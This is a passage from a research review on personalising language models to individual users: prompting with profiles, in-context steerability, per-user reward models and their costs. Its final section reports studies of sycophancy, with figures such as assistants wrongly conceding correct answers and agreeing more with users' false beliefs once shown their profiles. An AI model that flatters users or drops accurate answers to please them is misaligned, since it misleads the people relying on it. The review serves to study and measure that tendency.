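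A selective prompt may avoid some of this. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) describes users by how much weight they give to each basic value in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security and tradition. The researchers wrote 1,501 scenarios in which values conflict and took 152 value profiles from a nationally representative survey. Prompts that mentioned only the values relevant to the question worked better than prompts with the full profile or with demographic facts, but a person or a system has to select the relevant values.

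Pooled ratings could in principle also teach a model to ignore irrelevant details about a user. Raters would have to see user profiles alongside questions that don't call for them, and give lower ratings to answers that used the profile.

### What telling the model is worth

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Zervas, 2026) compares stating preferences with another way of serving individuals, which is to use software called a router to choose among several models' responses. Zervas estimated users' preferences and used the estimates to evaluate routers against a baseline that always served the model with the highest average value to users. A router that considered only the prompt had a predicted win rate of 54% against this baseline, and one that also considered the user's preferences had a predicted win rate of 65%. A router no better than the baseline would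 win 50% of the time, so considering the user's preferences accounts for 11 of the 15 points gained.

Describing the user's preferences in the baseline model's prompt worked about as well as the personalised router. This is probably the most direct recent support for the view that a shared model can adapt to what it is told, because one model matched a router that chose among the outputs of several. Combining the two methods worked better still, so each captured something the other missed. The router made its gains while picking models with lower average benchmark scores, so a response that is worse by a general standard can be better for a particular person.

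However, these win rates are predicted from estimates of what users would prefer, rather than from users' choices between the competing responses. They therefore miss anything people care about that the estimates leave out. A router that picks the response with the highest estimated value will also tend to pick responses whose value is overestimated, so it will look better than it is unless it is scored on separate data. The gains also depend on having the responses already written. Choosing a model before it had written anything worked less well, because the router then had to predict what each model would write.

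Evidence from people's actual choices comes from shopping and reading. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues gave GPT-5 a user's past reviews and descriptions of products or books, and had it predict what the user would choose, without training it for the task. They compared it with collaborative filtering, the standard recommendation technique, which predicts a person's choices from the recorded choices of many people. Collaborative filtering needed about a million recorded interactions to match GPT-5, ranging from 0.8 to 10 million on three Amazon datasets and from 0.3 to 1 million on three from Goodreads, a book review site.

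Cruz and colleagues suggest that this is because words describe qualities that many items share. A reader's complaint that a novel was too slow in the middle is evidence of how they would judge other slow novels, whereas a purchase records one choice and no reason. They used language models to turn the reviews into lists of qualities and each user's preferences over them, and the lists predicted choices as well as the original text did. Combining text with recorded interactions gave better predictions than either alone. The study doesn't test whether a model can write a suitable answer, and people who post reviews may be unusually good at explaining their tastes. It does show that a general model can infer a lot about one person from a small amount of text.

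### The objection from in-context steerability

Other evidence suggests that training a text predictor to be an assistant makes it worse at using this kind of information. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) calls this ability in-context steerability. A model has it if new information in the prompt can shift its outputs against its own defaults. The paper contrasts this with using examples in a prompt to bring out knowledge the model already has, such as how to translate a sentence. A model can be confident in advance about the answers to a translation task, but to write an email in a particular user's style, it has to start with many possibilities open and narrow them down as it sees how the user writes.

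Sorensen and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the instruction-tuned versions that developers release as assistants. They tested Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Qwen3 (14 billion). Each prompt described a task and gave some examples from a single source, in many cases one person's earlier answers or judgements. The model then had to predict the next example from that source. The researchers tried three prompt formats on each instruction-tuned model and kept the best result, which, if anything, should have favoured those models.

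Across 76 comparisons on tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, the instruction-tuned model was significantly less accurate than its base model in 35, about the same in 33 and significantly more accurate in 7. (The published counts add up to 75.) Two of the seven improvements were in predicting which chatbot answers an individual would prefer. This task is the closest of them to personalisation, but it is also close to what instruction-tuned models learn in training.

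The results for loss were much worse. Loss is −log of the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer, so it is high when the model is confident and wrong. Gemma and Qwen had higher loss after instruction tuning in all 50 comparisons. Llama's loss was higher in 11 comparisons, about the same in 11 and lower in 3. On tasks with free-text answers, loss rose in 117 of 144 comparisons and fell in 2.

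When Gemma predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll on subjects such as religion and politics, instruction tuning lowered its accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4% but raised its loss from 1.50 to 4.10. That rise is equivalent to the probability it gave a person's real answer falling from 22% to 1.7%. The instruction-tuned model was right nearly as often, but it gave far too much probability to the answers it predicted.

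The same happened on the five multiple-choice datasets that Sorensen and colleagues set aside for their final tests. Averaged over these datasets and the three model families, base models were right 42.6% of the time and instruction-tuned models 42.7%, but average loss more than doubled, from 1.58 to 3.73. On these datasets, instruction tuning therefore made the models' confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. That matters less if an assistant only has to give its best guess at what the user wants than if it must also decide whether to act on the guess or ask first.

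Instruction tuning did not make the models worse at using examples in general. On eight ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in only 2. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning may give models defaults too strong for a few examples to override, or may focus too much on tasks with one right answer, but did not test either explanation.

The proposed remedy, Spectrum Tuning, is a further round of training on data from more than 40 sources. Each training sequence has a description of a task followed by examples in random order, and the model learns to predict each answer from the text before it. The model has only the description when it predicts the first answer, so it does best by spreading probability over all plausible answers, then adjusting to the examples as it sees them. When applied to base models, Spectrum Tuning lowered loss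 in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied with the base model in the other. Accuracy mostly stayed level.

The same training also worked on models that had already been through instruction tuning. Their loss ended up only 8% higher than that of models trained from the base version, compared with more than two and a half times as high before the training. Instruction tuning therefore suppresses steerability without destroying it. But much of the training data consisted of sequences of answers from the same person, so restoring steerability this way requires a record of which answers belong together. Pooling discards that record, although the finished model does not need to know who its user is.

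These findings may not apply directly to the assistants people use now. The models had 8 to 14 billion parameters, small even by 2025 standards. Their instruction tuning combined several methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF, let alone that of pooling ratings. The tests also measured how well a model predicts a person's answers, not how well it writes for them. An assistant could guess someone's views on immigration poorly and still write them an excellent summary in the format they asked for.

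One weakness of the Spectrum-tuned models supports the case for ordinary instruction tuning. In a test with open-ended prompts, they often failed to follow explicit requirements such as "In five words". Instruction-tuned models are better assistants overall, and much of what they learn is to follow plain requests. Spectrum Tuning made models better at inferring what someone wants from examples, but somewhat worse at following explicit instructions.

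### Preferences that users state and preferences that a model must infer

A model can have one of these two abilities without the other, even when the information is the same sort of text in a prompt. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Llama 3, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, predicted people's choices. In one condition, the prompt contained all of the person's recorded answers. In the other, a separate network condensed the same answers into 32 numbers and used them to adjust the model's internal activity directly. That network had learned from the linked answers of many other people, so it serves here as a measure of how much more the model could have drawn from the prompt.

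On the World Values Survey, the prompt contained about 130 statements that the person had endorsed, such as "religion is important in my life". The learned method was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than prompting overall, but the two were about equally accurate on the questions that divided people most. Xu and colleagues also replaced each person's information with somebody else's, a check similar to the swap test. Both methods lost about the same amount of accuracy, so the prompt supplied as much information specific to the person as the learned method did.

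The second task used simulated diners, each with a fixed taste for spicy and for vegetarian food. The model was not told these tastes and had to infer them from 24 choices between suggested meals. Here the prompt was nearly ten points behind. The simulated choices were so noisy that even perfect knowledge of a diner's taste would give only 66% accuracy, so the prompt's accuracy was at most about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. The tasks differ in other ways, and a stronger model might spot the pattern easily. Still, the model made reasonable use of people's statements about themselves but hardly any use of the preferences implied by their choices.

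Real histories are messier than this one. *Fleet Pilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an assistant often has fewer than ten past interactions to go on, that interests and goals can change within days or hours, and that the same person wants different things from different requests. A long history can distract the model with stale or contradictory evidence. A summary avoids this but may drop rare or recent preferences.

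Asking users what they want would be simpler, but their answers are incomplete. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares the interests that 698 news readers declared with the articles they clicked on. A reader's most-clicked category was among their declared interests 77% of the time, compared with 62% when the researchers shuffled the declarations among readers. But the declared and clicked categories overlapped by only 23% on average. Readers usually named their main interest but left out much of what they went on to read.

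Some preferences may be hard to put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of predicting which texts people reward, for example with votes, prizes or journal acceptance. One model learned directly from the texts and outcomes. The other could use only criteria that can be written down, including some applied by a language model. In programming, mathematics, journalism and law, written criteria captured at least 85% of what the first model could predict. The figure was much lower for some tasks in creative writing and peer review, and across the less articulable fields it fell as low as 61%. The study measured preferences shared by whole communities and grouped purely personal taste with noise, so it gives no estimate for individuals. But there is no obvious reason why people would find their private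 tastes easier to describe.

How specific a statement is matters a lot. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used the PRISM dataset, in which 1,396 people first said how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. People who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that other participants saw as strong in it. But their priorities barely predicted which measurable features of the text they would reward. Length, which the survey had not asked about, mattered most. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase in length of one standard deviation went with a rating 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale.

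Comments about length were more informative. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their feedback on earlier conversations gave length less weight when they rated later ones, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. A model can therefore act on a request for shorter answers in a way that it can't act on a statement like "I value helpfulness". Participants wrote this feedback after reading some answers, which may be when people can best say what they want.

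Even then, participants' ratings did not fully match their requests. Those who leaned one standard deviation more than average towards asking for brevity gave a bonus for length that was about 0.8 points smaller, but they still rated longer answers higher. Longer answers also tended to seem more factual and informative, so these people may have wanted the same content in fewer words. Simply cutting answers in half would have met their request but might well have pleased them less.

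## The case for keeping individual ratings in training

Because people's ratings can reveal what their words leave out, some researchers want to keep individual ratings in training. They have nothing against combining many people's ratings, because one person seldom gives enough of them to train a reward model. Their objection is to deleting the record of who gave each rating. With that record, developers can use everybody's ratings to learn what people have in common, and each person's own ratings to learn how that person differs:

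r(x, y, u) = r₀(x, y) + δ_u(x, y)

Here r₀ is the part of the score that all users share, and δ_u is a correction for user u. Pooling sets the correction to zero for everyone, while training a separate reward model for each user shares nothing between them. Methods between these extremes differ mainly in how they keep the correction simple enough to learn from a few ratings. They can help only where people disagree because of lasting tastes, not where raters pick more or less at random.

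### A learned representation for each user

P-RLHF, a method from Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, gives each rater an embedding, which is a list of numbers that training adjusts:

e_u = e₀ + o_u

Everyone shares e₀, and o_u is the individual's offset from it. The embedding goes in front of the prompt, where it works like a few extra words that nobody had to write. Li and colleagues train the embeddings and the language model together with direct preference optimisation, and count each comparison twice:

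loss = α · loss(using e_u) + (1 − α) · loss(using e₀)

The part that uses e₀ trains the model's default for unknown users. In a variant for large groups, each embedding is a weighted mix of a few shared vectors, so the model can use one person's ratings to learn about others with similar tastes.

Li and colleagues first tested the method on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts that records which worker made each choice. They replaced the choices of ten workers so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three. An empty summary best satisfies the simulated preference for shorter summaries, but no real reader who likes short summaries wants an empty one.

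A test on PRISM is more relevant to the dispute about prompts, because both P-RLHF and the ordinary model it was compared with received text about each user, including stated preferences. Any advantage should therefore come from the ratings. GPT-4o, simulating the user, preferred P-RLHF's answers in 62–66% of cases. This result is weak because it rests on 76 answers for 20 users, which gives a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and ties counted as wins for both sides. Ten of the users had also contributed no ratings to training, so the model had only e₀ and the text for them. A larger test, in which the personalised model received no text about the users, gave a similar result, 65% over 256 conversation turns from 70 users.

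### A hidden variable inferred from a few choices

P-RLHF learns offsets only for people whose ratings are in the training data. Variational preference learning, from Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, can also handle newcomers. It treats the user's tastes as a hidden variable z, and trains a network called an encoder to estimate z from a handful of that person's choices, C_u. The estimate is a probability distribution q(z | C_u), because a few choices leave room for doubt. The reward model then scores answers as r(x, y, z). Training maximises

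E[log σ(r(x, chosen, z) − r(x, rejected, z))] − KL(q(z | C_u) ‖ p(z))

where E is an average over values of z drawn from q. This average is high when z helps to predict the person's other choices. KL measures how far the estimate is from p(z), a general distribution over users, so the encoder has to find real evidence in the choices before it places someone far from the typical user. A new user compares two to eight pairs of answers from a fixed list, and the encoder estimates z without further training.

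Poddar and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which every answer has scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Their simulated users each cared about one quality. With two kinds of user, a pooled reward model based on GPT-2 predicted 50% of choices and the personalised one 75%. With four kinds, the figures were 53% and 61%. The pooled model was bound to do badly because the researchers had removed the comparisons on which all users agreed. They also randomly flipped some of the answers used as evidence about each user. The personalised model still beat the pooled one with a quarter of these answers flipped, and matched it with half flipped, when the answers carried no information.

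A known weakness of the method is that, when each user gives little feedback, the encoder can give nearly everyone the same z, which the reward model then learns to ignore. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a variant in which the reward model relies heavily on z when the estimate is clear and stays close to an unpersonalised model when it is not.

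### A weighted sum of shared features

A simpler approach is to describe every answer by a few features and every user by how much they value each one:

r_u(x, y) = w_u1 φ₁(x, y) + w_u2 φ₂(x, y) + … + w_uJ φ_J(x, y)

The features φ are the same for everyone, and only the weights w_u are personal. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) both use this formula. The second paper calls its method PReF. Training looks for the features and weights that together best predict all the raters' choices, so nobody has to choose the features. When Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe the features PReF had found, its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness".

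For a new user, the features stay fixed and only the weights are unknown. Suppose that there are two features, detail and warmth, and that the user compares three pairs of answers:

- Two answers differ only in detail, by one unit. The user picks the less detailed one.
- Two answers differ only in warmth, by one unit. The user picks the warmer one.
- One answer is both more detailed and warmer than the other, by one unit each. The user picks the other.

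If w₁ is the weight on detail and w₂ the weight on warmth, the chosen answers lead by −w₁, w₂ and −w₁ − w₂. The estimated weights are those that minimise

−log σ(−w₁) − log σ(w₂) − log σ(−w₁ − w₂) + ½(w₁² + w₂²)

The last term is a penalty on large weights. Without it the weights would grow without limit, since larger ones fit these three choices better. The minimum is at about w₁ = −0.69 and w₂ = 0.11, so this user seems to dislike detail and to like warmth slightly. On a new question about any subject, the model predicts a 64% chance that the user would prefer a brief, cool answer to a detailed, warm one. If the user answered 15 questions in the same pattern, the weights would be about −1.83 and 0.61, and the chance would rise to 77%. A pooled model trained mostly on ratings from people who like detail would choose the detailed, warm answer.

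After these three choices, asking about another pair that differed only in detail would reveal less about the user than offering a choice between a little extra detail and a lot of extra warmth. PReF therefore asks about the pair for which its prediction is most uncertain. In one test, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, point out that the model can be uncertain about a pair even when the user's past choices already settle it. Their method automatically scores answers on qualities such as correctness, drops those that the past choices rule out, and asks about the remaining trade-offs.

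Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, combine weighted features with the idea of estimating a distribution for each user. They replace the usual σ(gap) with

σ(μ / √(1 + πv/8))

where μ is the average score gap across the features, weighted for this user, and v measures how much the features disagree about the gap. When μ is 1 and the features agree, the preferred answer has a 73% chance of winning. If v is 4, the chance falls to 65%. Training then puts less trust in comparisons where the user's tastes seem to pull in different directions.

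### Comparisons with a pooled reward model

Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with a pooled reward model and with a separate model for each user. One dataset had 84 simulated users, each with two traits, such as a liking for long answers. The other was PRISM with ratings from language models added, because PReF needs several people's judgements of the same answers and PRISM has no such overlap. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF scored 10–15% higher than the pooled model at predicting that user's preferences. The separate models needed about 25 times as much data to match PReF.

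PReF also did better than prompting. PRISM's participants had each written instructions for an assistant. Answers that followed these instructions beat unpersonalised answers 62% of the time, while PReF's answers did so 77% of the time after five ratings and 80% after ten. This seems to favour ratings over written instructions, but language models supplied many of the ratings and also judged the results, so it may be weak evidence about the participants themselves.

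The same paper has better evidence from 28 volunteers, who each chose between two answers to 30 prompts. PReF used the first 15 choices to estimate the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, one answer was GPT-4o's default and the other was a version adapted to the volunteer, who did not know the purpose of the choices had changed. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. These are real users judging answers made for them, which is rare in this field. However, the study did not include a swap test, which would compare the adapted answer with one adapted to somebody else, so part of the win rate may reflect better answers in general.

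Adapting a reward model to individual users helps much more when raters disagree strongly. Barreto and colleagues simulated 120 raters, then tried to predict the choices of three new users from 10 to 90 comparisons each. When the raters had broadly similar tastes, giving the reward model personal weights helped little with two of the new users, whose choices mostly matched the majority's, but clearly helped with the third. When the raters had opposing tastes, the pooled model's accuracy fell to chance, while the model with personal weights did about as well as before. With ten comparisons, it also predicted two of the three users better than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did with the same comparisons in their prompts, and matched them on the third. Both are 2024 models, and newer ones may make better use of examples.

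### Turning past choices into text

A person's ratings can also be useful when the model has no parameters specific to that person. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) presents SynthesizeMe, a method that turns these ratings into a prompt. A language model predicts which answer the user chose in some past comparisons and gives a reason for each prediction. The method discards the reasons that led to wrong predictions and keeps the set that best helps to predict the user's other choices. The language model uses this set to write a short description of the person. The description and a few of the most informative past choices then go into the prompt of an unmodified LLM judge, which predicts the user's next choice.

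Ryan and colleagues built a benchmark for this task called PersonalRewardBench, which is different from Ma and colleagues' Personalized RewardBench. It contains choices by 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and 723 participants in PRISM. The median Chatbot Arena user made 7 comparisons, and the median PRISM participant made 22. The researchers kept only questions that seemed open to personalisation and pairs of answers on which five LLM judges disagreed, so the benchmark is deliberately hard.

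SynthesizeMe's gains over an unpersonalised judge were small. With Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) as the judge, the description and examples raised accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and from 54.4% to 57.0% on PRISM. With the smallest model, the gain was about half a point on each. Across seven other models, SynthesizeMe helped in 12 of 14 tests, but the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest judge on Chatbot Arena, fell there from 68.1% to 66.4%. On Chatbot Arena, it took about five past choices to beat the unpersonalised judge, and each further choice added about 0.8 points.

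A pooled reward model did much better than any of these Llama judges. Ryan and colleagues fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama on ratings from the same two sources without personalising it, and it reached 71.5% on Chatbot Arena and 63.5% on PRISM. Adding SynthesizeMe's descriptions and examples to this model made no clear difference. With an 8-billion-parameter model, variational preference learning scored 55% and 58%, while a pooled model of the same size scored 68% and 64%. The comparison is not quite even because the pooled model had more training data, but that is a real advantage of pooling, which can use ratings from people who gave only one or two.

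SynthesizeMe's descriptions did contain some information specific to the person described. In 56% of cases, GPT-4o-mini judged that a description written by the largest model matched what its PRISM participant had said they wanted. The rate was 46–47% when the description was compared with a random participant's stated wishes. Since the descriptions are ordinary text, a model trained on pooled ratings can read them too. SynthesizeMe therefore needs a record of the user's choices when it answers, but the model doesn't have to be trained on that record.

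### Why datasets give different verdicts

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests eight methods on three datasets to find out when personal reward models help. P-SOUPS has six simulated users with opposing preferences in expertise, informativeness and style. Personal-LLM uses eight existing reward models as its "users". Only TL;DR has human choices, from its five most active annotators. In the table, a comparison is contested if any user disagrees with the others, and highly contested if at least 30% disagree with the majority.

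| Dataset | Contested | Highly contested | How often the majority's choice matches a user's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Personal-LLM | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

Personalisation helped most on P-SOUPS, where the majority vote matches each user's choice only slightly more than half the time. On TL;DR, nearly all the methods did about equally well. The majority already matched each annotator's choice at least 81% of the time, which left at most 19 points to gain, and some of the remaining disagreement was probably inconsistency that no model could predict. Personal-LLM falls between the two, but it shows most clearly who benefits from personalisation, because one of its users agreed with the majority on only 33% of comparisons. The pooled model did badly for that user, a separate model did well, and a version of P-RLHF that shared information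 between users was only partly successful.

That version of P-RLHF was the most accurate method on average, beating the second-best method, separate reward models for each user, by up to 6%. Sharing across users matters most when each person has given few ratings. Dong and colleagues had thousands of choices per user, whereas PReF's advantage was with about ten, so the success of separate models need not contradict Shenfeld and colleagues' results.

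Real differences between people may be harder to find than simulated ones. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) sorted 21 TL;DR workers into two groups and trained a reward model for each. The two models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices, compared with 52.1% for a pooled model. All three did little better than guessing, so this preliminary result is weak evidence either way.

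The most serious challenge comes from Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They split each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part, fitted both, and then set the personal part to zero. They used 200 users from Community Alignment, a multi-country preference dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons each. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, and personal weights did not improve accuracy even for users with more than 250 comparisons. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, a user's own weights predicted their choices no better than a random other user's. For new users, fitting personal weights to five comparisons made predictions about 1.2 points worse than using the shared weights alone, because the personal part fitted noise.

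A method may find nothing because it is too weak, so Eldagla and colleagues also tested theirs on simulated users with known differences. A simulated user's own weights beat another user's by 40 points. When they added an artificial preference to PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore find strong differences with the data available, though it could miss weaker ones. It also relied on fixed features from an existing, unpersonalised reward model, which may leave out some of what people disagree about. PRISM's participants also wrote their own prompts, which may already have revealed part of what set their ratings apart.

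Other researchers report gains on the same data. Lee and colleagues found that their method beat every alternative, including an unpersonalised reward model, on three datasets, one of which was PRISM. The disagreement might arise because they retrained a whole language model, though a small one, while Eldagla and colleagues kept theirs fixed. Some earlier results also need correcting. The developers of LoRe, a widely used weighted-sum method, told Eldagla and colleagues that a bug in its data preparation had affected its published accuracies. With corrected data, LoRe was about three points less accurate at predicting choices on Community Alignment than the reward model it was meant to improve.

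### What personalisation can cost

Dong and colleagues also tested whether fitting a reward model to one person made it less accurate in general. They used RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher in areas such as reasoning and safety. After training on individual users from Personal-LLM and P-SOUPS, reasoning and safety scores fell by up to 20%, a loss the researchers call a "personalization tax". Training on TL;DR left the scores largely unchanged.

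The test compared the reward model with the same model before this training, so part of the loss may come from retraining on narrow data, which could also happen with pooled ratings. It covered only reward models, not the answers of a chatbot trained on them. Still, it shows that Gârbacea's condition, that accuracy and safety should stay the same for everybody, is not met automatically. A weighted sum of features makes the condition easier to enforce because developers can restrict the weights or the features, as Barreto and colleagues suggest.

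### How many ratings each person must give

| Method | Ratings from a new user in the tests | With none |
|---|---|---|
| P-RLHF | None | Shared embedding, plus any text about the user |
| Variational preference learning | 2–8 | General distribution over users |
| PReF | 5–20 | All weights are zero, so every answer ties |
| Reward features (Barreto and colleagues) | 10–90 | No personal weights |
| SynthesizeMe | About 5 or more | Ordinary LLM judge |
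| Separate model for each user | Typically thousands | No model |

P-RLHF needs no ratings from a new user because it learns nothing personal about them until their ratings are included in training. The figures for the other methods are the amounts researchers tested, and good results with simulated users may not carry over to people whose ratings are inconsistent. PRISM's participants averaged fewer than six conversations each, so even ten comparisons may be a lot to ask of a new user.

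Some recent methods are designed to learn more from a new user's first few ratings. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains a reward model to adapt quickly, and gives it 50 comparisons from each new TL;DR user. *P-GenRM* (2026) groups earlier users' preferences into typical profiles and uses these to infer preferences that a new user's ratings don't reveal. In Dong and colleagues' tests, using the reward model of the most similar earlier user worked only slightly better than pooling. Group preference optimisation learns from many users how to generalise from a few examples. With 30 to 300 comparisons, it came close to models trained on a user's full data.

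None of this helps when someone who has rated nothing and said nothing about themselves asks their first question. The developer still needs a good default answer for that person and can learn it only from other people's ratings.

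## Adapting to the user and agreeing with the user

A model trained on pooled ratings learns not only a default answer but also how to respond to what users reveal about themselves. Some of the habits it learns serve users badly. For instance, if someone adds "I wrote this" to a poem, a chatbot tends to praise the poem more warmly. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling users what matches their views or pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It can look much like personalisation, because users with opposite views get opposite answers and may each prefer their own. But agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic, and neither is writing in a style the user asked for.

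*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave kinder feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions when users said they liked them, and harsher feedback when users said they disliked them. When users objected to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Sharma and colleagues thought raters' preferences were partly responsible. However, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), Perez and colleagues had found in 2022 that large models agreed with users' stated opinions even before RLHF, and that RLHF neither added to this tendency nor removed it.

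### How optimisation strengthens a small bias

Suppose a user states a false belief, and some of the model's possible answers agree with it while the others correct it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes agreement more common. Let p be the chance that the model agrees before reinforcement learning, and let β again be the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. At the exact optimum,

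odds of agreeing after training = p/(1 − p) × M_agree/M_correct

Here M_agree is the average of exp(score/β) over the agreeing answers, and M_correct is the same average over the correcting answers. Sycophancy increases if M_agree is larger than M_correct.

Suppose that 55% of raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, which gives agreeing answers a lead of 0.2, and that the model starts out agreeing 20% of the time. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 7.4, and the model ends up agreeing 65% of the time. A model that starts out agreeing only 0.1% of the time would reach 0.7%, so the bias has little effect on a model that is confident in the right answer.

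Training can make correcting answers less common even when they have the higher average score. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0.1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, an unusually persuasive one, scores 0.5. The agreeing answers then average 0.05. Training with β at 1 makes agreement slightly rarer, but with β at 0.1 the persuasive answer becomes much more common and agreement rises from 20% to 59%.

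The bias comes from comparisons in which one answer agrees with the user and the other does not. Raters may prefer the agreeing answer because it seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake. This can happen even if raters favour neither side of a debate. If they slightly prefer answers that agree with a climate sceptic when a sceptic is asking, and with an activist when an activist is asking, a reward model can fit both sets of ratings by learning to favour answers that match the views in the prompt. It can learn this without any record of who the raters were.

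Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and compared the average scores. The agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from larger samples made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

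Their proposed correction is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = β log(M_agree/M_correct)

The penalty applies only if it is positive. In the 55% example it is 0.2, which cancels the lead and leaves the model agreeing 20% of the time, as before. Shapira and colleagues proved that, of all the ways to prevent an increase, this penalty changes the trained model least. They did not test it, but Papadatos and Freedman had shown in 2024 that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward can reduce sycophancy. To use it, developers would need to know which prompts contain false beliefs and which answers endorse them. This is feasible for matters of fact but much harder for advice, where users often imply their beliefs without stating them.

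### How much of it comes from the raters

Raters slightly favour answers that agree with the user. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer a rater would choose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

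Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, distinguished misplaced agreement from justified agreement. They used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers were in three datasets of human comparisons. In Anthropic's data, the chosen answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a difference of 10.6 percentage points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment.

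Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. For correct factual claims, the difference was about 14 points in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. For mistaken moral claims, it was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena but 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. Overall, chosen answers were at most 2.3 points more likely than rejected ones to contain misplaced agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that raters may reward agreement for good reasons while the model learns only that agreement is rewarded, but they did not train a model on the data to test this.

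Some sycophancy also develops before any training on comparisons. Yao and colleagues tested 13 saved versions of open models, from raw text predictors to finished assistants. Every raw model shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted further when the suggestion was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. Raw models mostly kept a correct answer when a user merely objected to it, but every version with further training abandoned correct answers more often. The increase began when the models were trained to imitate example answers. Later training on comparisons reduced this tendency in one family of models, Tülu 3, and increased it in another, OLMo 2. The main tests used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, so larger models that reason at length may behave differently.

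Language models used in place of human raters can add their own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write scoring guides for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. One guide rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model on guides for 20 such values, which they had picked because they expected them to increase misplaced agreement. Misplaced agreement was about three percentage points more common than after training on guides for the opposite values. Training on guides for 20 values picked at random gave mixed results.

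### What happens when the model knows who is asking

The largest effect Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured came from giving an already trained model information about its user. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to elicit misplaced agreement, for 953 synthetic personas and sent them to 14 models under 13 conditions. The conditions differed in whether the message followed a one-paragraph profile, a long conversation, both or neither. A language model graded the answers. On 299 examples, it agreed with the majority of three human graders 92% of the time, and all its errors were false positives.

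Placing the persona's own profile directly before the message raised misplaced agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. All 14 models got worse, but by very different amounts. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Misplaced agreement without a profile | With the user's profile | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 41% | 62% | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 46% | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29% | 43% | 14 |
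| GPT-5 Mini | 15% | 25% | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5% | 8% | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 50% | 2 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3 |

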